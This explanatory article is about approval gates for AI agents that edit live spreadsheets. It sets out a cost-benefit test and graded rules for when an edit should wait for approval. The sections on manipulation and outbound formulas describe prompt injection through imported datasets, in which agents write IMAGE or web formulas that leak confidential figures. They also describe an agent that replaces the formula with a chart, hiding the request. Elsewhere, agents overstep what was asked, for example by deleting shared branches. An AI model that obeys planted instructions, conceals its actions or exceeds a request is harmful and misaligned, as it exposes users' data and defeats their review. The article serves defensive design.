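# Approval gates for AI agents that edit spreadsheets and other live documents

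## What an approval gate is, and why live documents need different ones

An approval gate is a point where software holds an AI agent's action until a person allows or refuses it. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are small programs that do things like read a range of cells or write to one. Coding agents commonly use gates, asking before they run a command on a programmer's machine. Agents now work inside spreadsheets too. *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*, a May 2026 guide from the security firm PromptArmor, lists products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and half a dozen smaller companies.

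A spreadsheet is often a live document, which means that edits take effect immediately. The file recalculates, saves itself, updates for co-authors and may contact outside services. A silent action is a change that an agent makes to such a file without asking first and without a notice the user is likely to see. Many silent actions are harmless, and few users would tolerate a program that asked before bolding each heading. The hard part is choosing which edits should wait for approval and giving the user enough information to decide.

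### From request to recalculation

For example, a workbook might have two sheets. Revenue holds a five-line forecast, and Benchmarks holds industry growth rates that someone downloaded from a trade website and pasted in. The user uses the agent's side panel to ask it to bring their growth assumption into line with the industry median.

The model receives that request as text, along with a list of tools it may call. *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment for spreadsheet agents built on real Excel, with tools to find headings, read a range, fill in formulas, clear cells and delete rows. The instructions tell the model to inspect a small part of the workbook, plan the smallest edit that will do, make it, then recalculate and read the cells back. The model may issue up to 20 read-only calls at once, but it must make write calls one at a time and never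 in the same turn as reads, so that edits do not collide.

In the example, the agent reads Benchmarks, works out a median of 8%, and issues a call to write 8% into cell B2 of Revenue. Nothing in the workbook changes until the program runs that call, so a gate belongs just before that step. The toolset of Chi and colleagues also includes a code interpreter for jobs the other tools cannot do, so a gate that recognises only the cell-writing tools will miss an edit made by a script.

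Commercial products follow much the same loop. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, Copilot draws up a step-by-step plan, edits the workbook directly and checks the outcome, while the user watches and can press Stop. This editing mode is the default, and users have to switch modes to see the plan first or to keep the answers in the chat panel.

### What one write sets off

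The agent changes a single cell. The forecast then looks like this:

| Cell in Revenue | Content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | Growth rate, typed in | 5% | 8% |
| B3 | This year's revenue, typed in | $4.00m | $4.00m |
| B4 | Next year's revenue, B3 × (1 + B2) | $4.20m | $4.32m |
| B5 | Next year's costs, typed in | $3.90m | $3.90m |
| B6 | Next year's profit, B4 − B5 | $0.30m | $0.42m |

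Adding three percentage points to the growth assumption has raised the profit forecast by 40%, in a cell the agent never edited. Microsoft's *Excel Recalculation* explains that Excel tracks which cells depend on which, marks every direct and indirect dependent of a changed cell as "dirty", and in automatic mode recalculates them immediately. Automatic mode is the default, according to Microsoft's *Change formula recalculation, iteration, or precision in Excel*, and Microsoft supports Copilot's editing only in that mode. So when Copilot changes an assumption, Excel immediately updates the figures that depend on it.

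If the file is stored on OneDrive or SharePoint, AutoSave then uploads changes every few seconds, and co-authors see them almost as quickly. Microsoft's *What you should know about AutoSave* warns about a user who opens a budget to try out some hypothetical figures, means to close it without saving, and finds that they have already replaced the real ones. A writer can decide when a draft is ready to use, but changes to a live workbook take effect within seconds. If a colleague copies the $0.42m into a board presentation, undoing the change in the workbook won't correct the presentation.

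A write can also reach outside the company. Excel's WEBSERVICE function takes a web address and returns data from it, according to Microsoft's *WEBSERVICE function*. An outbound formula is one that, like this, contacts an outside address when the program calculates it. Suppose the agent wrote one into Revenue to fetch fresher benchmarks. With automatic calculation on, Excel could send the request before anyone had looked at the cell, and the request could include figures from the workbook.

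This is why rules from coding agents transfer badly. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent can edit files inside the user's project without a check, because the user can review the edits later through version control, which records every change. That is reasonable for code, since an edited source file normally does nothing until someone runs it. But a spreadsheet formula runs as soon as it is entered, so a gate that checks commands but not edits would let the agent's formulas take effect without review.

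### Four arrangements called "human in the loop"

People use "human in the loop" for several arrangements that give a person very different amounts of control. In the strictest, the user approves each action, so the write to B2 waits until they allow it. Under plan approval, the user agrees beforehand to a plan such as "read the benchmarks, take the median, update the growth rate", and the agent then carries it out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in one of its steps. For example, the user could approve this plan and the agent could still take the median of the wrong column.

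A warning tells the user about a risk but doesn't necessarily stop the agent. A banner above the grid reading "this file contains data from outside your organisation" blocks nothing. An interstitial is a warning screen that blocks the next step until the user responds, and it works as an approval gate only if that step is the agent's action. If the screen appears only when the user opens the workbook, it does not block the later write to B2. The last arrangement is review afterwards, in which the user checks the changes once the agent has finished. This suits the growth rate if nobody has yet relied on the forecast, but not an outbound formula, because the request has already been sent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls review at that point notification rather than control.

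*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts Baum and Laux's test for whether a person is *in* the loop or *on* it. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce output without them, and on the loop if it runs by default and they can only correct it. By this test, even a Copilot user who watches the edits closely, ready to press Stop, is on the loop.

People also behave differently at each point. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures suggest that people read plans, but they don't establish that plan approval is safer. A plan offers more to disagree with, including matters of taste, and most single commands are harmless.

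### Six choices in the design of a gate

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how these prompts vary. It surveys 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026, and finds that 15 of the 21 systems pause at run time to ask a person. It compares the prompts along six dimensions, which need some adapting for workbooks because the systems surveyed were coding, computer-use and enterprise platforms.

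The object of approval is what the user says yes to. It can be a single call (write 8% to B2), a batch of related edits, a whole plan, a before-and-after view of the changes, or a wider permission, such as access to a second workbook.

Granularity is how much a single approval covers. It may cover one write to B2, every use of the cell-writing tool, or everything the agent does until the user closes the file. Approving a whole tool is riskier in a spreadsheet than it sounds, because if the same tool writes both numbers and formulas, a user who approved it to enter the 8% has also approved formulas that send data outside the spreadsheet.

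The trigger determines when the gate asks for approval. Some systems ask before every action. Others ask when an action matches a dangerous pattern, when a rule the user wrote requires it, or when the agent's confidence is low, as it might be if Benchmarks held two plausible medians. Several coding agents let the model work freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and ask only when it needs to act outside it. A scratch sheet in the sample workbook, which the agent could edit freely while a gate protected Revenue, would not be sealed off in the same way. It would still be part of the live file, and an outbound formula there would contact an outside server just as it would from any other sheet.

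An approval gate also needs response options, at minimum allow and deny. Many products add "always allow", a standing permission that covers later actions as well. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person edit the action before approving it. This is by far the most useful option for the growth rate, because a user who thinks 8% is too optimistic can change it to 7% and carry on.

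The fifth dimension is how a system counters approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after many requests. "Always allow" is the most common measure in production, but Wang and colleagues think it has the worst long-term effect on security, since each click lets the agent do more without asking. They prefer screening by risk, which would let the 8% through without a question and stop an outbound formula. RTBAS, an academic prototype, blocked every targeted attack in its tests with a 2% loss of usefulness, yet none of the 21 systems had adopted the approach in April 2026. That has begun to change. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check of each action the default in Claude Code for most paying individuals and teams, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. The check mostly blocks a risky action and leaves the agent to find another way, so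 it replaces many of the questions instead of choosing which ones to ask.

Finally, approval gates differ in how much information they show. Some ask only "Allow this action?", while others show the raw text of the call, an explanation of the risk, or a full comparison of old and new. Wang and colleagues found that prompts for plans and file changes show the most information, and that single-command prompts, which people see most often, show the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 31 of the 290 reports it analysed to prompts that showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. This problem is worse in spreadsheets. "Write 0.08 to B2" describes the agent's call completely and accurately, but it doesn't show what will happen to the profit in B6.

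### Mistakes and manipulation

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) separates two safety problems that a gate has to deal with, agents that do damage by accident and outsiders who give them hidden instructions. Anthropic divides the accidents into those where the agent misjudges what its action will affect and those where it understands the goal but goes further than the user would have agreed to. In one of the company's examples, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code), and the agent started deleting the shared copies on the server. Similarly, an agent asked to tidy Benchmarks in the sample workbook might delete rows that Revenue depends on.

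An outsider can influence the agent through prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines as instructions in external content that try to make the model do something the user did not ask for. Benchmarks is external content. Nobody at the company wrote it, perhaps nobody read it closely, and the agent reads its cells as part of the same input as the user's request. In both spreadsheet attacks that PromptArmor documents, the hostile text came in with an imported reference dataset.

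The size of this second danger is still debatable. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that worked in half of its test runs. Anthropic reports that an outside firm it commissioned made 720 attempts in July 2026 on each of three Claude models running with the automated check, and that none succeeded. Willison would like more independent confirmation. The test covered a coding agent with browser tools rather than a spreadsheet add-in, and Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* still tells customers to use the product only with spreadsheets they trust.

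The cause of a dangerous action hardly matters for an automated blocker, which should stop the action regardless, as Anthropic says of its own check. But a person asked to approve an edit needs different evidence for each cause. To catch a mistake, the user has to compare the edit with what they meant, so the prompt should show the old value, the new value, the other cells that will change and the source of the number. Some of the relevant context isn't in any workbook. If the 5% was a figure the finance director had promised the bank, only the user knows that, and Wang and colleagues argue that making models more capable won't supply this kind of missing context.

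To catch manipulation, the reviewer needs to know different facts, namely where the data would go, which data would be sent, and whether the user had asked for anything like this. When OpenAI's software detects that ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for approval. The agent's own explanation is much less reliable here than when the agent has made a mistake, because a mistaken agent will usually describe its edit honestly, whereas an injected instruction can shape both the action and the description. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind on anticipated attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to mislead the human reviewer. The software should therefore write the approval prompt from the tool call itself.

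The gate cannot distinguish a mistaken agent from a manipulated one, because both issue calls of the same form. It can identify the type of action awaiting approval and show the reviewer the relevant details. For a new number in B2, it should show the cell before and after the change, and for a formula that would contact an outside address, it should show the destination and the data to be sent.

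## Which edits should need confirmation

Whether an edit should wait for approval depends on whether anyone can undo it, whether it sends data out of the document, how many cells and people it affects, whether someone would notice an error, and whether the user asked for it or the agent inferred it.

### Five properties of an edit

Some edits can be undone more fully than others. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that scores an agent's tool calls by how fully a later call could reverse them. An action with an exact inverse gets full weight, one that can be only partly reversed gets less, and some actions count as reversible only while a certain condition holds. In the sample workbook, typing 5% back into B2 is an exact inverse. Downloading Benchmarks again after the agent has deleted it is only a partial remedy, because the new copy lacks any corrections people made by hand. Restoring yesterday's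 version of the file works only if no colleague has edited it since. Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips* advises users who want to experiment with Copilot's changes to turn AutoSave off.

Sharing a file or adding an outbound formula sends data out, which nobody can undo. *POLAR* gives actions with outside effects a score of zero. These edits should be treated separately from those that could harm the company by introducing an error, such as a wrong growth rate, because outsiders who plant instructions in a dataset are often after the data, and a copy of a company's forecast may be worth money to someone else.

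An edit's reach depends more on how the agent uses a tool than on which tool it is. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) grades tool calls by reversibility and "blast radius", meaning how much an action can affect. It puts renaming one of the user's own files in a low tier and bulk-deleting emails in the highest. Similarly, a call to a cell-writing tool might fill one cell or ten thousand. But the number of cells written is a poor guide by itself. Filling 500 cells on a blank sheet affects nothing else, while changing B2 alone raised the profit forecast by 40%. A gate should therefore count the cells that depend on the edit and account for who is using the results.

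Some wrong edits raise no error. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the ways coding agents specify an edit. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced failed cleanly when something was wrong. Edits that gave a line number corrupted 99.1% of files when the text had shifted by one line, and raised no error. A cell address is much like a line number. If a colleague inserts a row above B2 while the agent is working, the agent's 8% goes into the new blank row, Excel accepts it, and the forecast still uses 5%.

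An edit can also be wrong even when every number on the sheet is correct. *MBABench* (2026), a test of agents on finance spreadsheets, found that the Excel agents from Anthropic and OpenAI tended to type in calculated values, usually correct ones, where a professional would have written formulas. If an agent replaced the formula in B4 with a fixed $4.32m, the user would see no problem until they next changed the growth rate and the forecast stayed the same. The interface affects how likely users are to notice such an edit. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Pista, a research agent that shows the formula and data range behind each step so that users can check it without opening individual cells.

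The last property, whether the user asked for the edit, is hard to judge because most requests leave something out. In an example from *AgentAbstain* (2026), "clean up my Gmail" could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact standard, based on the claims that a user takes for granted when making a request. A user who says "Delete the old benchmarks sheet" assumes that only one sheet fits the description and, usually, that nothing depends on it. Under this standard, the agent may act only if, for each claim, it has seen that the claim is true, the user has settled it when asked, or the agent tells the user about the doubt while they can still undo the action.

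Zhao and colleagues tested 36 agents on requests such as cancelling a flight reservation for a named person when two reservations matched. When the search listed both reservations, only 6 of the agents went ahead in more than half of their runs. When it showed one reservation but gave the total as two, 23 of them did. Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-6 series, never went ahead in either case. But when the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, the same three models went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs.

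Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent's lookups return the same results whether there is one match or two, the agent is equally likely to act before asking in both cases. Spreadsheet agents often inspect only part of a workbook, so one that has found a row labelled "Growth rate" may have no sign of another on a different sheet, and better judgement would not reveal it. Because the agent can't flag every ambiguity, software that can search the whole workbook should do some of the checking.

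### When a prompt is worth the interruption

A simple test combines these properties. Let p be the chance that the edit is wrong, q the chance that the user catches the error when asked, L the loss that catching it avoids, and c the cost of asking, which is mostly the user's time. The user pays c every time the gate asks, but gains L only when the edit is wrong and they catch it. So the gate should ask when

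p × q × L > c

An edit is more likely to be wrong (higher p) if the agent inferred it than if the user spelled it out. The loss from a wrong edit (L) rises with the number of cells and people affected, and rises steeply if data leaves the document. It falls if someone would soon notice the error and could easily undo it. The probability that the reviewer catches a wrong edit (q) depends on what the confirmation prompt shows, and it falls as people see more prompts.

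The figures in these three cases are illustrative:

| Edit | p | q | L | p × q × L | c | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting headings | 0.05 | at most 1 | 30 seconds | at most 1.5 seconds | 5 seconds | No |
| Overwriting 400 inputs | 0.03 | 0.6 | 7,200 seconds | about 130 seconds | 20 seconds | Yes |
| Adding an outbound formula | 0.001 | 0.5 | $200,000 | $100 | about $0.33 | Yes |

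Confirming a formatting change takes the user 5 seconds and would save only 1.5 seconds on average, even if they caught every mistake. For the overwrite of the 400 inputs, L is the two hours it might take to trace the error and restore the figures. For the outbound formula, L is the assumed cost of leaking confidential data, and c is the cost of 20 seconds of work by someone who earns $60 an hour. The formula is 30 times less likely to be wrong than the overwrite, but the potential loss is so large that the case for asking is much stronger.

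The reasoning goes back to Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). A mixed-initiative interface is one in which either the user or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. He gave each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If G means that the user wants the action, E is the evidence and A is acting, then the expected utility of acting is

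p(G|E) × u(A,G) + [1 − p(G|E)] × u(A,¬G)

The expected utility of asking, like that of acting, depends on how likely the user is to want the action. If they do want it, asking is usually a little worse than acting because it takes a moment of their time. If they don't, asking is better. This produces two probability thresholds. The program should do nothing below the lower one, ask between the two, and act above the higher one.

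The one-action test is the upper threshold with particular numbers put in. Suppose asking always loses c and, when the edit is wrong, recovers q × L on average. Asking then changes the expected outcome by p × q × L − c compared with acting silently, so the agent should act silently only if the chance that it is right exceeds 1 − c/(q × L). This threshold is 83% for the formatting (with q at 1), 99.5% for the 400 inputs and 99.9997% for the outbound formula.

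The test leaves out the chance that a user refuses a good edit, though a designer can add that loss to c. It also treats each edit separately. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should Users Check?* that Horvitz's model covers single decisions, so deciding where to stop for confirmation in a long task, where errors build on one another, takes a different calculation.

In practice, nobody knows p or L for a given edit. But the gate only has to determine whether their product is above or below c, and the product is often far from c. In the examples, p could be six times lower for the 400 inputs, or nearly 300 times lower for the outbound formula, and asking would still be worthwhile. Horvitz also noted that designers or users can set the thresholds directly, without calculating utilities, and LookOut let its users do so. For example, a finance team that says "always ask before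 changing the assumptions" has in effect set a threshold.

Two benchmarks also give some evidence about p. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested 20 agents on building financial spreadsheets and found numerical accuracy below 60% on tasks rated medium or harder. Most errors came from misread instructions or poor professional judgement, such as paying a full monthly salary twice a month. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) found that agents often failed to identify which cells needed changing. Both benchmarks test whole tasks with many edits, so they don't measure p for a single edit, but they make 3% seem reasonable for a change to 400 inputs. A company could get a better figure from its own records by counting how often users reverse each type of edit.

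The objection is stronger when someone is manipulating the agent. Attackers can change their methods in response to the gate, so last year's rate of bad outbound formulas may be a poor guide to this year's. An attacker who knew which actions ran without a prompt would try to use those. For actions that send data out, a fixed rule is safer than an estimate of p.

The fixed rule may need to block some outbound formulas instead of asking the user to confirm them. With q at 0.5, users miss half of the bad ones, so the expected loss is still $100 per formula after the prompt. A formula that nobody requested is rarely worth that much, so the gate should block it. If the user requested the formula and named the source, p might be only 1 in 100,000. The expected loss from missed errors then falls to $1. A useful formula may well be worth more than that, and asking still saves more than it costs.

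### Twelve actions, graded

The gate has four possible responses. *Allow* runs the edit without notice. *Notify* runs it and immediately sends the user a message with a way to undo it. *Ask* holds the edit until the user answers. *Block* prevents the agent from making the edit, so anyone who wants the change has to make it themselves.

The software should notify the user, because agents often don't. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the agents a reversible action and a tool to undo it, those that had been holding back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted when the search counted a second match, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

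The grades below are judgements based on the five properties. The last two columns separate edits the user clearly asked for from those the agent inferred.

| Action | Undo | Data leaves | Reach | Error noticed | If asked for | If inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting headings | Easy | No | Appearance only | At once | Allow | Allow |
| Filling empty cells | Easy | No | Few dependents | Usually | Allow | Notify |
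| Adding a formula that uses only this workbook | Easy | No | Few dependents | Sometimes | Allow | Notify |
| Sorting a table | Easy at first | No | Whole table | Sometimes | Notify | Ask |
| Overwriting one input | Easy with the old value on record | No | All dependents | Sometimes | Notify | Ask |
| Overwriting hundreds of inputs | Hard once others rely on them | No | Many dependents | Rarely | Ask | Ask |
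| Replacing formulas with fixed values | Hard after a delay | No | Every later update | Rarely | Ask | Ask |
| Deleting a sheet | Partial | No | Every formula that uses it | Often | Ask | Ask |
| Adding an external link or outbound formula | Impossible for data already sent | Yes | Whoever controls the address | Rarely | Ask | Block |
| Running a script | Depends on the script | Possibly | Anything the script can access | Rarely | Ask | Block |
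| Sharing the file | Access only | Yes | Every recipient | Rarely | Ask | Block |
| Erasing the log of the agent's changes | Partial | No | Every later review | Rarely | Block | Block |

Some of these grades need qualifying. A number format that displays 8.4% as 8% can mislead a reader, so the user should get a notice of that change. Overwriting one input moves up to "ask" if the result is about to go to a bank or a board. The grade for scripts applies only to code that can act on the live workbook or reach outside it. An agent needs no permission to calculate a median in a sandbox, and the gate can grade the resulting write like any other.

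Users can make a deletion request safer by saying whether they think anything depends on the item. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, agents were asked to delete or close records that still had something attached to them. When the user didn't mention the attached items and the search result gave a count of them, a group of 27 agents went ahead in 67% of runs. The figure fell to 28% when the user wrongly said there were none, because this gave the agents a claim to check. "Delete Benchmarks, nothing uses it" is therefore a safer instruction than "delete Benchmarks", provided that the agent can see which formulas refer to the sheet.

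### Deny, allow, then ask a person

Software that applies grades like these needs to check them in a set order. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to structure agents, describes an approval gate with three stages. The gate checks deny rules first, and these override everything else. Allow rules then approve low-risk actions automatically, which reduces the number of prompts. Anything that neither set of rules covers goes to a person. Huang and Zhou classify actions by reversibility and by impact, meaning how much damage a wrong action would do.

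The order in which the gate checks its rules matters when a single call mixes different edits. Suppose the agent fills 200 empty cells and one of them contains an outbound formula that nobody requested. If the gate checked its allow rules first, it might classify the batch as a routine fill and allow all of it. Checking the deny rules first stops the whole batch because of that formula. Sending every unclassified edit to a person also prevents the agent from silently using a new Excel function before anyone has written a rule for it.

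Huang and Zhou also warn about actions that are safe individually but dangerous together, and recommend nested limits on what the agent can do to address them. A gate that requires confirmation to overwrite 400 inputs at once needs such a limit, because an agent could overwrite them one at a time. Counting the inputs the agent has overwritten since the user's last request would catch this.

The main design choice is how finely to divide the categories. Huang and Zhou write that categories that are too coarse delay safe actions, while overly fine ones make the classifier itself a burden to maintain. Coherent, which makes another spreadsheet agent, uses coarse categories. According to its *Agent modes and approvals* documentation, the "Ask for edit" mode covers formatting cells as well as writing formulas and deleting sheets. This is easy to understand, but by the test above, many of the prompts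 will not be worth the interruption. In any mode, the agent may also stop to confirm before it replaces filled cells. Coherent suggests that users who want a replacement name the exact range, which turns an inferred edit into a requested one.

A more fine-grained approach is to have a second model judge every action in context. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small guard model to read the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the proposed action, then choose whether to execute, ask or refuse. The same edit can therefore require confirmation in one context but not in another. For example, changing "the growth rate" might need a question if the workbook has two, but not if an earlier step has established which one the user meant.

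In Chen and colleagues' main test, the guard sent unnecessary questions about 5% of the actions that should have run, and ran 5% of those that should have waited for an answer. The corresponding error rates for Claude Opus 4.7 were 14% and 15%. The comparison favours the guard, because the researchers trained it on the same labelling scheme they used to score the results. On an email service absent from its training, the guard's error rates rose to 16% and 8%.

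Letting 5% to 8% of the doubtful actions through is tolerable for single inputs, but that rate is much too high for outbound formulas. Chen and colleagues let the deployer adjust a threshold for each service. Their balanced settings, which minimize the sum of the two error rates, were 0.78 for a password manager and 0.50 for a database of tables. Minimizing that sum treats a needless question as just as bad as a missed one, but by the arithmetic for the 400 inputs, the loss from an uncaught error is 360 times the loss from a prompt. A sensible gate would use fixed rules for the bottom four rows of the table and a cautiously set guard model for the doubtful cases above them.

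A gate can also require evidence from the agent before asking the user to confirm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that were falsely accused of a mistake by a user and then damaged correct work while trying to fix it. One of the remedies blocked destructive calls until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time, which cut harmful corrections by about 72%. In a spreadsheet, a user who wrongly insists that a total is off could lead the agent to overwrite a correct formula, and the gate would record the edit as requested. This is a good reason to ask before replacing formulas, even when the user seems to have requested the change.

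### What Anthropic documents for Claude in Excel

Claude in Excel, since renamed Claude for Excel, has one of the more detailed published lists of actions that need approval. Anthropic's *Claude in Excel*, an early 2026 help page from the product's beta, says that Claude warns the user before overwriting existing data. It also lists seven families of functions that trigger a confirmation pop-up. The right-hand column below gives the property that best explains why each family needs confirmation.

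| Family | Functions | Main property |
|---|---|---|
| External data | WEBSERVICE, STOCKHISTORY, STOCKSERIES, TRANSLATE, CUBE functions | Data leaves |
| External imports | IMPORTDATA, IMPORTXML, IMPORTHTML, IMPORTFEED, FILTERXML | Data leaves |
| Dynamic references | INDIRECT | Errors are hard to notice |
| Command execution | DDE | Reach |
| Code execution | CALL, EVALUATE, FORMULA | Reach |
| File access | IMAGE, FILES, DIRECTORY, FOPEN, FWRITE, FCLOSE | Reach, data leaves |
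| System information | REGISTER.ID, RTD, INFO | Reach |

The list is strongest on data leaving the document and on code that can act beyond the workbook, where the test most favours asking. INDIRECT is the exception. It turns text into a cell reference and doesn't send anything anywhere by itself, but a reader may not be able to tell from the formula which cells it uses, so an error or a trick is easier to miss. IMAGE is in the file access family, but it can load a picture from a web address, so it is also an outbound function.

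The documentation covers ordinary edits in much less detail. The overwrite warning addresses undo, but the page doesn't specify whether the edit waits for an answer, whether replacing a formula with its current value counts as overwriting data, or whether deleting a sheet brings up a prompt. It gives no threshold for the number of cells, so changing one input and changing 400 appear to be treated the same. Claude does highlight every cell it updates and add explanatory comments, which helps users notice mistakes afterwards.

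The list also applies whether or not the user asked for the function. A user who types "use WEBSERVICE to get today's rate from our treasury site" gets the same pop-up as one whose agent added the function unprompted. Under the grading above, the pop-up is right in the first case, but the gate should block the formula in the second.

A list of function names is easy for software to check, but somebody has to keep it up to date. During the 2025 research preview, Anthropic listed only WEBSERVICE under external data, and it added the other functions in that family later. A mid-2026 version of Anthropic's help page still had the full list. The current documentation has dropped it and says only that users must confirm when Claude proposes a "risky operation". It keeps the overwrite warning and lists macros and Visual Basic scripts as unsupported, which in practice blocks them. Claude may still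 ask about the listed functions, but an administrator who wants to know whether a particular function or deleting a sheet will trigger a prompt now has to try it on a test workbook.

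## Formulas and links that send data out as soon as they are written

A formula that sends data out is the clearest case for an approval gate, because neither undo nor version history can recall data that has already left. ICAEW's *Unlocking the IMAGE function*, a tutorial from a British accountants' institute, shows Excel displaying a web picture as soon as the user enters an IMAGE formula. To fetch the picture, Excel sends its address to the server that hosts it. PromptArmor's *CellShock*, a report on Claude for Excel, points out that whoever runs the server can read any data in the address. If the agent in the sample workbook put the $0.42m profit forecast into such an address, an outsider could have the figure before the user looked at the cell.

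A later review of the sheet may not find the formula. In some of PromptArmor's tests, Claude checked the cell before the picture loaded, concluded that something had gone wrong, and replaced the formula with an ordinary chart. The user would have seen the chart but no trace of the request.

Removing an outbound formula after it has run is still worthwhile, because some keep sending requests. According to Google's *Learn more about Import functions*, three of the Google Sheets functions that import web data check for updates every hour while the file is open, even if nobody edits it. Deleting and re-entering one of these formulas also triggers a new request, so anyone investigating a suspicious formula should keep a copy of it as plain text.

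The gate has to hold each edit until the user approves it. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a gate that failed to do this in Notion, a service for shared documents. The assistant asked users whether they trusted an outside site, but the software saved the edit and the user's browser requested the picture before the user answered, so the data went out either way. In the demonstration, the data came from a hiring tracker and included salary expectations and notes on candidates. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that screens such reports, which closed it as "not applicable". Notion fixed it on 7 January 2026, the day PromptArmor published.

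Notion's email assistant had a related weakness in that it loaded external images in unsent drafts. A gate should therefore preview an outbound formula as text, because loading the image would send the request before the user could refuse it.

### Which formulas act at once

The functions that contact outside addresses do so at different times. The table applies when no warning or setting in the spreadsheet program stops the request.

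| Family | Examples | When the request leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Image loading | IMAGE in Excel and Google Sheets | When the cell calculates |
| Web requests | WEBSERVICE in Excel | When the cell calculates |
| Web imports | IMPORTDATA, IMPORTXML, IMPORTHTML and IMPORTFEED in Google Sheets | When the cell calculates, then hourly for the first three |
| Links to other workbooks | Workbook links in Excel, IMPORTRANGE in Google Sheets | When the program fetches or refreshes the linked data |
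| Clickable links | HYPERLINK in both | When someone clicks |

A clickable link leaves time for review, but the person who clicks may be a colleague who never saw the agent's work. If the address contains figures from the workbook, the gate should treat the link like any other outbound formula. A plain link to the website where the benchmarks came from is much less dangerous. Under the grades in the previous section, the gate would block it because the user didn't request it, but asking the user is enough.

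Links to other workbooks are harder to classify because the risk depends on where the other file is. A link to a workbook on an unknown server contacts a machine outside the company, while a link to one on the company's own drive does not. IMPORTRANGE copies cells from another Google spreadsheet, and Google's *Allow only certain external connections for Apps Script and Sheets* explains that the user needs permission to view the source file. This requirement protects the source from strangers, but not from an agent working with the user's permissions. If the agent imports a salary table into a file that the user has shared with a supplier, the supplier can read the salaries.

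The text of a formula doesn't always include the address it sends a request to. Microsoft's *IMAGE function* recommends putting a long address in a separate cell and referring to that cell in the formula. Editing what looks like ordinary text can then change where the request goes. A gate should follow such references when it checks a new formula, and afterwards treat any edit to the referenced cell as an edit to the formula.

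### Ramp Sheets: formulas with no approval step

Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and expense software, launched Ramp Sheets on 18 November 2025. Ramp presented it as an experiment from a small team, "powerful, but not perfect". Users could upload an Excel file, and an agent would search the web, clean up the data and write complex formulas. The agent could edit the spreadsheet without anyone's approval.

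PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* demonstrates how an agent can leak data through a formula. A user opened a workbook that held a confidential financial model and imported industry growth statistics from an outside source into a separate tab. The statistics contained hidden instructions. When the user asked the agent to compare the company's figures with the industry's, a request close to the one in the sample workbook, the agent followed those instructions. It collected figures from the financial model and wrote an image formula whose address included them. When the program calculated the formula, the figures appeared in the log of a server standing in for the attacker's.

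Ramp Sheets showed no approval prompt, so the user had no chance to refuse. PromptArmor had found a nearly identical weakness in Claude for Excel, which did ask for approval, but its prompt didn't show the formula until Anthropic redesigned it.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Ramp's security address on 19 February 2026 and followed up on 27 February and 13 March. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March and said the report had arrived while the company was moving between disclosure programmes. On 16 March, 25 days after the first report, Ramp told PromptArmor that it had resolved the issue at about noon that day.

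Ramp didn't explain in its published statement what it changed. It could have added an approval prompt, stopped the agent from writing image formulas, restricted the addresses that formulas may contact, or tried to filter hostile instructions out of imported data. These fixes would protect customers to very different degrees. A filter might miss the next attack, while a ban on outbound formulas would still work even if the agent were fooled again.

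In a later interview for *Building Ramp Sheets* (2026), a case study by MESCIUS, which supplies the spreadsheet component, Ramp's engineers said they tried calculating formulas on their own servers before settling on calculating them on the user's side. If Ramp Sheets already worked this way in February, the request in the demonstration probably left from the user's browser, where a firewall around Ramp's servers couldn't have stopped it. A fix could go in the browser, which can enforce a list of addresses that a web page may contact. PromptArmor recommended that measure to Notion, but whether Ramp adopted it is unknown.

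In the security section of *The #1 AI spreadsheet editor, built for financial modeling and analysis*, as of November 2026, Ramp promises not to train models on customers' data, not to keep spreadsheet data after a session, and to run on audited infrastructure. None of these measures would prevent a formula from sending data elsewhere during a session. A customer can learn more by asking the agent to insert a picture from the customer's own website and checking whether the software asks for approval first.

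PromptArmor sells risk reports on AI vendors and monitors those vendors for its customers, so it benefits when findings like these alarm people. There is little doubt that the weakness existed, since Ramp acknowledged an issue and reported fixing it. It is less clear how likely the attack was to succeed, because PromptArmor chose the workbook, dataset and request, gives no success rate, and reports no theft from a real customer. For the test in the previous section, the case supports a large L but gives almost no information about p.

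### The warnings Excel already had

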